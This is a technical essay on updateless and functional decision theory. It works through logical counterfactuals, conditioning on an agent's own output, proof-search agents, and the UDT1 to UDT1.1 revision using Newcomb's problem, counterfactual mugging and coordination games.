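### Supposing the impossible

If S in fact returns "one box", the statement that it returns "both boxes" is mathematically false. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes complaints from his referee report for a philosophy journal, and several of them concern the supposition that S returns "both boxes". In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

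The supposition also seems to make the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. It would then be certain of some premises without being certain of what they entail, which the ordinary laws of probability do not allow. Schwarz also asked what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first, does FDT still return B′ in the second? If it doesn't, the theory might recommend an act because of what a different act would achieve in another problem.

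Schwarz saw no need for logical counterfactuals. He thought an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible because such agents could exist. In Newcomb's problem the predictor studies whoever is about to choose, so a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two interpretations of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can refer to whatever algorithm I use in the situation being considered. "If my algorithm recommended one box" then describes possible situations, including some in which I use a different algorithm. The phrase can also refer to the particular function I actually use, and then the supposition may be impossible. Kocurek argues that the first interpretation is enough for the verdicts that FDT's supporters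 want in the standard cases. The second matters only for an agent that is certain which function represents its decisions and stays certain while making the supposition. Few humans are in that position, though Kocurek allows that an artificial agent with access to its source code might be.

Dai's agent has that access. It reads S and asks what S should return, so the easier interpretation would require it to treat its own identity as an open question. The two suppositions also differ in what they cover. For example, two unrelated teams might happen to write S and run it on the same input, with each copy gaining if both cooperate. A copy that supposes "S returned 'cooperate'" imagines both copies cooperating, but one that supposes "I were running a different program" has no reason to imagine any change in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares met a related difficulty with a variant of FDT in which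 the agent imagines using some other function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent really uses, so the agent must also imagine that predictors of this function respond as though it behaved like the imagined one. In their view, that brings the impossible supposition back.

Kocurek thinks that philosophers can handle the impossible supposition where it is needed. Some already reason with impossible worlds ranked by their similarity to ours, and others extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. He prefers to treat such a supposition as a change in how we interpret the words that state it. To answer the worry about incoherent probabilities, he separates the "not" and "and" in the theorist's laws of probability from those in the agent's own thinking. An agent can then be certain of something it would write as "A and not A" while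 the theorist's description of its beliefs obeys the usual laws.

This shows that the supposition need not violate the probability calculus, but it doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should have. Kocurek concedes that the space of possible reinterpretations is vast and that agents have to pick out a few reasonable ones. He suggests that designers might build graphs for particular applications, or let artificial agents learn which graphs work best.

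### Links between mathematical facts

Yudkowsky faced the problem of the missing graph in a 2010 discussion of timeless decision theory, his earlier proposal. One remedy he considered was a complete account of which mathematical facts make others true. His correspondent asked whether the links in such an account would be logical inferences or something else, and what would keep them from forming a circle. Logical inference has no direction of its own, since "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". Yudkowsky agreed and suggested keeping symmetric inferences among the mathematical facts and using arrows only from those facts to the physical world.

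He still thought that mathematics behaves somewhat like causation. If two unreliable calculators show 17 and a third shows 18 for the same sum, we conclude that the answer is probably 17 and that the third is wrong. The most natural way to picture this reasoning is with the true answer as a common cause of the three displays.

The harder task is to decide which correlations an agent should carry into its supposition. Suppose Omega says that you will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma as agent X, and X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If Omega found the match by looking at what you and the paper each did, your cooperating would not have changed the paper. But if you had compared your program with another player's and shown that they return the same output, before you knew what it was, a change in your output should carry over to the other player's. Yudkowsky proposed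 that an agent controls something only if the correlation between them doesn't depend on anyone having already computed the agent's output. He admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe two obstacles to writing UDT with a graph. First, the designer needs a way to find the agent's algorithm in the environment, even if an opponent has disguised it or written it in another programming language. An opponent might also copy the agent only some of the time. Suppose it does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A correct graph gives the agent 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for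 defecting. To draw that graph, the agent has to discover from the opponent's code that the opponent's action depends on the agent's algorithm and on a random variable. Second, the designer has to specify how a change at one node affects algorithms that correlate with the agent's algorithm but don't refer to it.

Solving the second problem would make the graph unnecessary. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, because the environment is itself an algorithm, the same reasoning could go straight from "the agent returns a" to the resulting utility. Yudkowsky's correspondent made much the same point in 2010, asking why one shouldn't solve decision problems directly with a module that detects dependence among computations.

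Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which, so they may be treating the claim as an open possibility. The comparison therefore supports conditioning under logical uncertainty at least as well as it supports counterfactuals. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem is not well posed. If a program halts and returns one value, standard arithmetic proves that it does, and jessicata denies that there are any true counterfactuals about what would follow if it returned another. If so, FDT is ill-defined. The criticism is explicitly about the formula in the 2017 paper and does not cover UDT or evidential theories that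 use logical propositions. But if it is correct, UDT can't rely on such counterfactuals either.

### Changing one answer of an oracle

One construction uses probabilistic oracles and is meant to alter S's output without a graph. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, such as whether a program returns 1 with probability above one half. It can also answer questions about programs that consult it, and it is called "reflective" if its answers match the behavior of all such programs. Each player has a program, E, and their action is the oracle's answer to the question about E.

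In Newcomb's problem, let x be the player's action and y Omega's prediction, with 1 for both boxes and 0 for one. Both x and y come from asking the oracle about E, and the player's payoff is

1,000x + 1,000,000(1 − y).

To evaluate an action, the player replaces the oracle with a "masked" copy, which gives the answer under evaluation whenever anyone asks about E and answers every other question as before. If the masked answer is 1, x and y are both 1 and the payoff is $1,000. If it is 0, both are 0 and the payoff is $1,000,000, so the player takes one box. For similar reasons, it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against itself.

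Now suppose Omega asks about a different program, one that does nothing but ask the oracle about E and repeat the answer. This program always agrees with the player, but the mask doesn't apply to a question about it, because that is not a question about E. The prediction y is now the same whichever action the player evaluates, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better. A player of this kind also fails to cooperate with a program that is logically equivalent to its own but slightly different in form.

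Changing only the oracle's answer about E can leave its other answers inconsistent with the change. A new oracle that gave the altered answer and was otherwise reflective would spread the change to every program that depends on it, but such an oracle may not exist. If a program always returns 1, for example, no reflective oracle can report that it doesn't. Conditioning is easier to apply to the extra program. An agent that can prove the two programs agree, but does not yet know what they return, will raise its probability that one returns a given answer when it conditions on the other returning that answer.

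### Four ways to suppose an output

*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, splits the supposition into two choices. It starts from Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver's rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and paying him costs 1. Suppose the traveller is already in town. Physical causation raises no problem about what he knows, because an act's effects lie in the future and he can't have observed them. In a logical graph, however, "I am in town" lies downstream of "my algorithm pays", and he has observed that he is in town. If he keeps this knowledge while evaluating his options, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so he refuses. If he forgets it, refusing means the driver leaves him in the desert, so paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 0.

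The agent therefore has to decide whether to forget what it knows about downstream facts, as well as whether to cut the incoming arrows:

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | refuses to pay the driver | pays the driver |
| **Leave incoming arrows** | refuses to pay the driver (this is EDT) | pays the driver |

According to the post, it is unclear which of the two options on the right is better. Unlike an agent that cuts, an agent that forgets and does not cut would pay in the logical version of XOR blackmail, the puzzle in which a truthful letter links payment to good news. It also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs.

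UDT evaluates outputs by its original probabilities, so it has no observations to forget, and the table's two columns give the same result for it as far as observations are concerned. The dispute about its mathematical intuition module is over the table's rows. On the evidential reading, the module leaves the incoming arrows in place, so it doesn't need to locate them. On the counterfactual reading, it must find and cut them.

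The same post ends up with an agent that never updates on observations, because updating can lead an agent to count its copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the sleeper cannot remember earlier wakings. One way of updating on being awake makes tails twice as likely as heads. If the sleeper also considers that her decision settles both bets if the coin lands tails, she counts the second waking again and accepts odds of four to one. EDT and FDT share this defect, because both credit one decision with what many copies do.

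*Operationalizing FDT* finds the arrows using conditional independence, which statisticians use to learn causal graphs from data. Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, and each causal graph implies a particular pattern of independence. Two variables alone are not enough to determine an arrow's direction. For example, the earlier table for S and the predictor program Q would fit an arrow either way.

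A third variable can help show which way the arrow between S and Q points. Suppose S returns "one box" with probability 0.6, and Q makes an error with probability 0.1 whatever S returns. Q then returns "one box" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The chance that Q made an error is 0.04 / 0.58, or about 7%, if it returned "one box", and 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%, if it returned "both boxes". Errors are therefore independent of S's output but not of Q's, which fits arrows from S and the error to Q but not arrows from Q and the error to S. If S returned "one box" with probability exactly 0.5, the error rate would be 10% whatever Q returned, and the direction would be hidden again. The post argues that real causal graphs are rich enough to resolve such ambiguities, because some dependence relation will show that an arrow is wrong.

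This method requires an agent that is still uncertain about what S and Q return. Once it knows, all the probabilities are 0 or 1 and there are no correlations left. One remedy is to rewind the agent's beliefs to a time before it knew. For example, an agent that uses logical induction could return to its probabilities from an earlier step.

The post's other remedy measures how much the proofs of two statements have in common, and doesn't rely on ignorance. If the shortest proof of A and B together is shorter than their two separate proofs combined, the statements are dependent. Since people often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, the author would extend the measure to heuristic arguments. One reader objected that it can detect only positive dependence, because having a proof of A never makes B harder to prove, even when A is evidence against B.

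Even with these tools, the agent in the post's recipe starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, then checks it against the independence relations and revises it. The author says a proper formalisation would remove the guess, and remains very uncertain whether a decision should rest on evidence or on logical causation.

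## The case that the theory leaves the matter open

A third reading stays closer to the 2009 post than the other two. Dai did not say where the module's probabilities come from, so on this reading UDT leaves their source open, and conditioning and logical counterfactuals are two ways to supply them.

Older theories leave a similar term open to interpretation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of studying for an exam depends on the probability of passing "if" one studies, and the article then discusses how to interpret that probability. Evidential and causal theorists interpret the "if" differently but share the rest of the formula. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* likewise distinguishes EDT, CDT and FDT by what each has the agent suppose about its choice.

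### What McAllister's restatement fixes

In McAllister's restatement of UDT1, the 2009 version of the theory, the only condition on the function M(X, Y, E) is that its values be nonnegative and sum to 1 for each input and output. The probabilities for one output don't constrain those for another output or another input, and the designer never has to state how likely S is to return Y.

McAllister deliberately leaves the extent of the module's access to the world programs' source code out of the definition, because Dai does not explain how the module works. McAllister writes in a footnote that Dai seems to suppose full access, but that the formalism does not need it. The agent only has to know enough to assign probabilities to histories, given how it responds to inputs.

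The restatement does impose some requirements. The agent must be indifferent between outputs that have the same distribution over histories, because the utility function has no separate term for the output. Every output must also have a distribution, even one the agent is certain it will not return. Conditioning cannot supply a distribution for such an output, so a designer who uses conditional probabilities must either guarantee that no output has probability zero or add a rule for those that do.

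Surprisingly, the form does not even guarantee that the agent is updateless. A designer could set

M(X, Y, E) = P(E | S receives X and returns Y).

These values are nonnegative and sum to 1, and an agent using them updates on its input as a textbook EDT agent does. Dai avoids this updating in the mugging by giving the heads run and the tails run fixed weights of one half in the utility function. But if Omega used the parity of an uncomputed digit of π instead of a coin, the parity would be part of the mathematics that M covers, and McAllister's conditions would let M assign probability 1 to whichever parity the input revealed.

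A designer can also meet the conditions with an M that leads to any choice they want. M can put all its probability on the best history when evaluating the desired output, and on the worst history when evaluating any other. Vladimir Nesov raised this objection in a forum discussion, after McAllister had defended UDT1 by presenting a module that gave the right answer in one puzzle. Nesov called this cheating, since one could "prove" in the same way that an agent makes the worst possible choice. He thought the module had to be a general algorithm that works out its probabilities from the world programs. McAllister replied that he was only proving that a successful agent of this kind exists. He also proposed a minimal standard: M should give probability zero to any history in which S returns something other than the output under evaluation. Conditioning and counterfactuals both meet that standard,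 so it gives no reason to prefer either.

One might accept most of this freedom. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a subjectivist view on which people have looked too hard for a single correct procedure for logical counterfactuals. On this view, counterfactual beliefs are like other beliefs, which the laws of probability constrain but don't determine, so the task is to find the few constraints that separate rational counterfactual beliefs from irrational ones. But normalisation is too weak to be the only constraint. An agent that satisfies only normalisation might take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or pay any blackmailer, so the open form gives no advice until someone supplies a module.

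The possible fillings also require different inputs. *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object* considers treating a decision theory as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over world states, which is almost exactly what M is. It points out that, of the three main theories, EDT needs the state described by a probability distribution, CDT by a causal model, and FDT by a logical model. This fits Dai's view that conditioning is the simpler filling.

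### When the module is a conditional distribution

The evidential claim adds to McAllister's form the requirement that M(X, Y, E) equal P(E | "S returns Y on X"), where P is the agent's own credences. Neither Dai nor McAllister works out what this rules out, but doing so takes only elementary probability.

With a single input, some joint distribution always satisfies the equation, so its content lies in the words "the agent's own credences". Newcomb's problem shows what they add. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.70 to S returning "one box" and 0.66 to the predictor program Q returning "one box". At least two joint distributions fit those figures:

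| S returns | Q returns | Linked | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one box" | "one box" | 0.63 | 0.462 |
| "one box" | "both boxes" | 0.07 | 0.238 |
| "both boxes" | "one box" | 0.03 | 0.198 |
| "both boxes" | "both boxes" | 0.27 | 0.102 |

In the linked column, the probability that Q returns "one box" is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9 given that S returns "one box", and 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1 given that S returns "both boxes". One box is worth $900,000 and both boxes $101,000. In the unlinked column, both conditional probabilities are 0.66, so one box is worth $660,000 and both boxes $661,000.

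An agent could have the credences in the unlinked column but a module that uses 0.9 and 0.1. It would take one box. Its M is the conditional distribution in the linked column, and it averages out to what the agent expects, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. But M does not match the agent's own conditional credences, which treat Q's guess as no evidence about S. Such an agent would be odd, but McAllister's conditions allow it. We can therefore use the averaging equation to rule out that a module is evidential, but not to establish that it is.

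With several inputs, the equation has some force even before anyone asks about the agent's credences. Let w(X, Y) be the probability that S returns Y on X. For any one input, exactly one of the statements "S returns Y on X" is true, so

P(E) = Σ w(X, Y) · M(X, Y, E), summing over the outputs Y.

The left side doesn't mention X. There must therefore be positive weights that make the mixture on the right the same for every input.

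The converse also holds, at least with finitely many inputs, outputs and histories. If such weights exist, then M is a family of conditional distributions of some P. Let R(E) be the common mixture. We can build P by drawing a history E from R and then, for each input X separately, drawing S's output, where Y has probability w(X, Y) · M(X, Y, E) / R(E). These probabilities sum to 1 over the outputs because R is the mixture. The joint probability of E and "S returns Y on X" is then w(X, Y) · M(X, Y, E), and dividing by w(X, Y), the probability that S returns Y on X, gives back M(X, Y, E).

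The module that updates on the digit of π fails this test. On the input "even" it gives probability 1 to the digit being even for every output, and on the input "odd" it gives probability 0. No weights can make a mixture of ones equal a mixture of zeros. The evidential claim therefore rules out updating on the input, while McAllister's form does not.

Passing the test shows only that some P exists. Whether that P is the agent's own depends on what the agent believes about its output before choosing, and neither Dai's procedure nor McAllister's has a step where the agent forms such a belief. If the agent never forms one, the evidential claim means only that suitable weights exist.

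### Kosoy's common framework

Vanessa Kosoy's 2014 rule conditioned on the statement that an algorithm produces a given output. In 2025, at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, she presented a framework that describes FDT and its rivals in the same terms. They all use a set of outcomes, a set of policies, and a loss function, which the agent tries to keep low. For each policy there is also the event that the agent's behaviour is consistent with that policy. One outcome can be consistent with several policies, because it doesn't show how the agent would have responded to inputs it never received.

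For FDT, the designer supplies a separate distribution for each policy, giving positive probability only to outcomes consistent with that policy, and the agent adopts the policy with the lowest expected loss. Kosoy interprets each distribution as a logical counterfactual, but formally this is McAllister's M with policies in place of single outputs, together with his minimal standard. A designer could insert conditional probabilities and still satisfy the definition, so whether the result counts as FDT depends on what the distributions mean.

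In Kosoy's version of EDT, the designer supplies a single belief and a tree of decision points. At each point, the agent conditions on having reached that point and on the policy it follows. To turn an FDT problem into an EDT problem, Kosoy must add the agent's belief about its own policies. Unlike her FDT rule, her EDT rule therefore starts from a single belief, which includes a forecast of the agent's own behaviour, and conditions on what the agent observes.

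The evidential reading of UDT keeps the single belief but doesn't condition on observations. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 if a coin lands heads. Under the policy of giving, "heads, gives" and "tails, paid" each have probability one half. Under the policy of refusing, the same probabilities apply to "heads, refuses" and "tails, not paid". An agent following Kosoy's FDT rule compares the two distributions and gives the $100. An agent following her EDT rule refuses once it reaches the decision after heads.

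Removing the decision point and conditioning only on behaviour brings back the problem with "if the coin lands heads, I refuse". The tails outcomes are consistent with both policies, and for an agent that expects to give, refusing is stronger evidence of being paid than giving is. Conditioning on what S returns on "heads" avoids this problem and recovers the FDT distributions. An updateless evidential rule therefore needs statements about the policy itself as well as descriptions of what happens.

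Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" when any two policies assign the same probabilities to the outcomes consistent with both. Her EDT and FDT rules agree on formally causal problems that have a tree of decision points. Newcomb's problem is formally causal, since no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking two. The mugging is not, because the two policies assign different probabilities to Omega paying on tails.

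Another of her examples shows that an EDT agent's choice can depend on its forecast of itself. Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise nothing. FDT recommends pressing A on both results or B on both results, which pays $4. An EDT agent that sees heads and thinks all its policies equally likely gives probability 1/3 to pressing each button on tails. A and B are then worth about $1.33 each, so it presses C. Kosoy adds that the agent can keep pressing C even when its forecast of itself is close to correct.

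She uses FDT as the standard for a correct choice, but says that it is unclear how to define its counterfactuals strictly and that, in a deeper sense, FDT is ill-defined. Her own proposal, "disambiguative decision theory", instead starts from a belief that combines the distributions for all the policies, without weighting them by which policy the agent expects to follow. For a broad class of problems, its choices match FDT's once the problem repeats enough times.

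### Filling the blank with proofs

A designer can also fill the blank without probabilities. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, described how in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His setting has no uncertainty about the world. A program called "world" takes no arguments, calls a program called "agent", and returns a utility, and the agent can read the source code of both. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that UDT has this feature as well: the agent is trying to control programs whose output is already fixed. The agent works as follows:

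1. Search through all formal proofs up to a set length for theorems of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u".
2. Find the theorem with the largest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, short proofs from the world program's code show that taking one box implies a utility of 1,000,000 and that taking both implies 1,000. The proofs don't require examining the agent's own code. The agent finds both theorems and takes one box.

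This procedure may seem to fail, because the agent returns only one output and a false premise implies anything. Slepnev replies that the agent makes the premise of the winning theorem true by acting on it. Suppose the search proved that taking both boxes implies a utility of 1,000 and also that it implies a utility of 9,000,000. Together, these theorems would prove that the agent does not take both boxes. But the agent would take both, because 9,000,000 is the largest figure, so this can happen only if the axioms are inconsistent. The argument covers only the winning theorem, and a theorem about a rejected output may still hold merely because its premise is false.

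Soares and Fallenstein class both proof search and graphs as attempts to formalise reasoning about impossible suppositions. A proved implication can be treated as a conditional probability of 1 only if its premise has positive probability.

Slepnev's later version, developed with Nesov, settles this for one kind of agent. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent consults an imaginary device that can tell whether a formal system F proves a given statement, however long the proof. The agent first checks whether F proves that it will not return some output, and if so, returns that output. Otherwise it looks for a utility that F proves to follow from each output, and returns the output with the highest utility. If F proves only true things, the first check never finds anything, because the agent would make the proved statement false by returning that output. F therefore rules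 out no output, and a probability function that respects F's theorems can give each one positive probability. Under any such function, the utility that F proves to follow from an output has probability 1 conditional on that output, so the probabilities of the outputs themselves don't affect the choice. If F proves a utility for every output, this agent does exactly what an agent conditioning on its own output would do. If F does not, Slepnev's agent gives up, whereas conditional probabilities could still rank the outputs.

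The equivalence fails when the implications are only probable. A commenter on the 2010 post considered replacing proofs with a function that assigns probabilities to statements such as "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", and Nesov once described the module in similar terms. The probability of an implication is the probability that its premise is false or its conclusion is true. In the linked column above, "if S returns 'one box', so does Q" has probability 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, while "if S returns 'one box', Q returns 'both boxes'" has probability 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. These probabilities sum to 1.3, so they cannot be values of M. An agent that is 99% sure it will not take one box would also assign a probability of at least 0.99 to every implication that starts "if S returns 'one box'", whatever the conclusion.

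The commenter saw a related danger. Suppose the world returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. An "evil" probability function might give 99% to "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1" and 99% to "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 5". The agent would then return 2, and both statements would be true, so checking the function's accuracy would not expose the problem. An agent that conditions avoids this particular trap if it has read the world's code and still gives some probability to returning 1, because it then gives no probability to returning 1 and receiving 1. Slepnev, who had spent time on Dai's mathematical intuition module, went further and thought it could not work, because proving that it did would require too many assumptions about good behaviour that real mathematical intuition does not satisfy.

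In the comments on the 2011 post, a reader suggested using conditional probabilities after all, with a small chance that a random chooser replaces any agent, so that every action has some probability. Slepnev objected that Newcomb's problem runs the agent twice, once for the act and once for the prediction, and that the idea would work only if both runs were replaced together. Suppose that the agent would ordinarily take both boxes, and that each run has a 1% chance of being replaced and producing "one box". If the replacements always occur together, taking one box guarantees a matching prediction and is worth $1,000,000. If they occur independently, the prediction is "one box" only 1% of the time regardless of the act, so the expected payoff is $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

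## Choosing one output or a whole input-output map

In the 2009 design, S chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai had assumed this would produce good behaviour across all inputs, because each choice takes account of its logical effects on other runs of S. In 2010 he found a counterexample and changed the theory so that the agent first chooses a complete input-output map and then applies it to its input. He named the new version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. Under UDT1.1, an evidential agent conditions on "S computes the map f" instead of "S returns Y on X".

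### Two numbered copies

In Dai's problem, Omega tells you that you are one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2, and that your number is 1. Each copy chooses option A or B, and the copies can't talk to each other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Both copies run S and differ only in their inputs. Let S(1) and S(2) be S's outputs on inputs 1 and 2. Under UDT1, the copy with number 1 has to ask what S(1) = A implies about S(2), and Dai argued that neither possible answer is right. Suppose it implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = B, so the copies match either way and get nothing. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = A, so A and B look equally good and the agent might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A.

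Some readers described how they would solve the problem themselves, for instance by having the copy with the lower number choose A. Dai replied that the problem isn't hard for a person. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could solve it by considering logical correlations alone.

### Conditioning on one answer

Dai's argument uses implications that are certain, but an evidential agent would use probabilities. Let its utility be the total payment, which is 20 if the copies differ and 0 if they match. If it gives probability 0.25 to each of the four pairs of outputs, S(2) is equally likely to be A or B whatever S(1) is. Both options have an expected utility of 10, and if S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

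Other starting credences work better:

| S(1) | S(2) | Credence | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 20 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 20 |
| B | B | 0.2 | 0 |

Each copy conditions on its own output:

- Copy 1: A is worth 20 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 14.3, and B is worth 20 × 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7.
- Copy 2: A is worth 20 × 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7, and B is worth 20 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 14.3.

Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they collect the money.

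Dai and Nesov disagreed about whether an agent would have credences like these. Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. He argued that the probabilities express logical uncertainty, so they depend on what the agent can prove with limited resources, and "1" and "2" are different inputs. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he saw nothing in UDT1 that would.

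Let a, b, c and d be the credences in the four rows of the table, from top to bottom, all positive. Copy 1 prefers A when bd > ac, and copy 2 prefers A when cd > ab. If b equals c, both conditions reduce to d > a, so the copies choose alike as long as they break ties the same way. Under that condition, Dai's symmetry argument holds for conditioning in general, and an agent that thinks (A, B) and (B, A) equally likely cannot win.

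If a equals d, the copies win whenever b exceeds c. If a and d differ, they may lose even when b exceeds c. Suppose a, b, c and d are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The agent still thinks (A, B) more likely than (B, A), but copy 1 values A at about 5.7 and B at 10, while copy 2 values A at about 4.6 and B at 11.4. Each copy expects the other to choose A, so both choose B and lose.

The reason is that conditioning on one answer averages over everything S might do on other inputs:

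The expected utility of S returning Y on X is a weighted average of EU(f) over the input-output maps f that give Y on X: EU(S returns Y on X) = Σ P("S computes f" | "S returns Y on X") · EU(f).

The weights come from the agent's forecast of its other answers. In this problem, the forecast decides whether the agent wins.

Logical counterfactuals about single outputs have the same problem. With uniform credences, an agent that sets S(1) to A and leaves its probabilities for S(2) unchanged values A and B equally. With the credences in the table, it values A at 14 and B at 6 on input 1, and the reverse on input 2, and it wins. If it thinks it is as likely to return A on input 1 as on input 2, the two copies again choose the same output.

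### Evaluating whole maps

McAllister gives UDT1.1 in the same style as UDT1. The module now takes two arguments, a map f and a vector of histories E, and returns M(f, E), the probability of those histories if the algorithm were to implement f. For every map the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summing over the vectors of histories E.

UDT 1.1 finds the input-output map f* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). An evidential agent would set M(f, E) to P(E | "S computes f"), where "S computes f" specifies S's answer to every input.

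For the numbered copies there are four maps:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

There is still a tie, but it now does no harm because neither copy uses its number in this calculation, so both break the tie in favour of the same map, say A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy then looks up the output for its own number. The credences that made both copies choose B no longer matter, because conditional on "S computes A on 1 and B on 2" the payment is 20, however unlikely the agent thought that map was, provided it had not ruled the map out.

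Nesov gave an intuitive account of why this works. Before an agent receives its observation, it controls both of its later copies. It is much less clear how a copy that has seen "1" could control a copy that has seen "2".

There are mⁿ maps from n possible inputs to m possible outputs, so with two outputs, ten inputs give 1,024 maps and thirty give more than a billion. Dai's inputs contain all the agent's memories and perceptions, which makes n enormous. McAllister pointed out that the agent can't assume a limit on its future memory, so there may be infinitely many maps, and an agent that calculates a sum for each would never finish. Nesov replied that an infinite object in a problem always comes with a finite description, which the agent could work from. McAllister agreed, but noted that the procedure as Dai wrote it compares the maps one by one.

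UDT1.1 is updateless by construction because its module M(f, E), unlike UDT1's, does not take the input as an argument, and the agent can choose f* before any input arrives.

Dai called the fix straightforward only where all the agents have the same source code and preferences. He also described two agents who are identical except in what they want. Both get 0 if they choose the same option, but if they choose different options, one gets 4 and the other gets 5. Who gets the 5 depends on who chooses what, and he saw no principled way for them to settle on one of the two good outcomes. He took the numbered copies as a sign that logical correlation might be too weak to solve such problems, since it could fail even when an agent coordinates with itself.

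### McAllister's repair

McAllister argued that the numbered copies don't require UDT1.1, because a UDT1 agent with a suitable module can win. His module is certain what would follow from each output:

| Input | Output | Predicted history | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B | 20 |
| 1 | B | both return B | 0 |
| 2 | A | both return A | 0 |
| 2 | B | copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B | 20 |

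Copy 1 therefore returns A and copy 2 returns B. McAllister defended these values as sensible counterfactuals. If someone altered only copy 1's run so that it returned B, copy 2 would still return B.

This was the module that Nesov called cheating. McAllister then tried to derive it from general requirements that don't mention the right answer. For each output, the module must predict one history with certainty. The agent must get the utility it expects from the output it chooses. If someone surgically changed one run's output, the result must match what the module predicts for that output. He worked through all sixteen values of M for this problem and found that every module meeting these requirements wins, with the copies returning either A and B or B and A.

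Nesov was not satisfied, and asked which of the two winning modules the agent would have and why a module should be certain of one outcome when nothing in the problem favours it. McAllister replied that an alphabetical tie-break would be enough here, but he was not optimistic that his requirements would work in general.

McAllister's module is also incompatible with the evidential reading. If its values were conditional probabilities, the agent would need some credence that S(1) is B. According to the module, both copies return B in that case, so "both return B" would have a positive probability. But on input 2 the module gives that history zero probability under either output, so its values on the two inputs can't come from a single state of belief.

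If an evidential agent assigns probability 0.98 to (A, B), 0.01 to (A, A), 0.01 to (B, B) and 0 to (B, A), its conditional probabilities are within about 0.01 of McAllister's, and it wins. But to do this it must already be almost sure that it will choose the winning pair, which is Nesov's complaint again.

### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing among equilibria

Slepnev used two games to explain what he thought UDT1.1 adds. Both rely on the idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In each game, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2.

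1. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing.
2. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

The $100 and $200 game has two equilibria, one for each button, and Slepnev said that UDT1 can choose between them. He was thinking of an agent that searches for proofs. Because Alice and Bob have the same observation, such an agent can prove that if all its instances press button 2, each wins $200.

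The game with instructions has one equilibrium, in which both players obey, but Slepnev argued that a UDT1 agent cannot reach it. A player told to press button 1 would need a proof that if everyone told to press button 1 complies, each wins $500. That doesn't follow, because the other player may have a different instruction, and their choice also affects the payment. A UDT1.1 agent instead looks for proofs about whole maps, such as "if all my instances obey their instructions, each wins $500". Slepnev concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not help choose among them.

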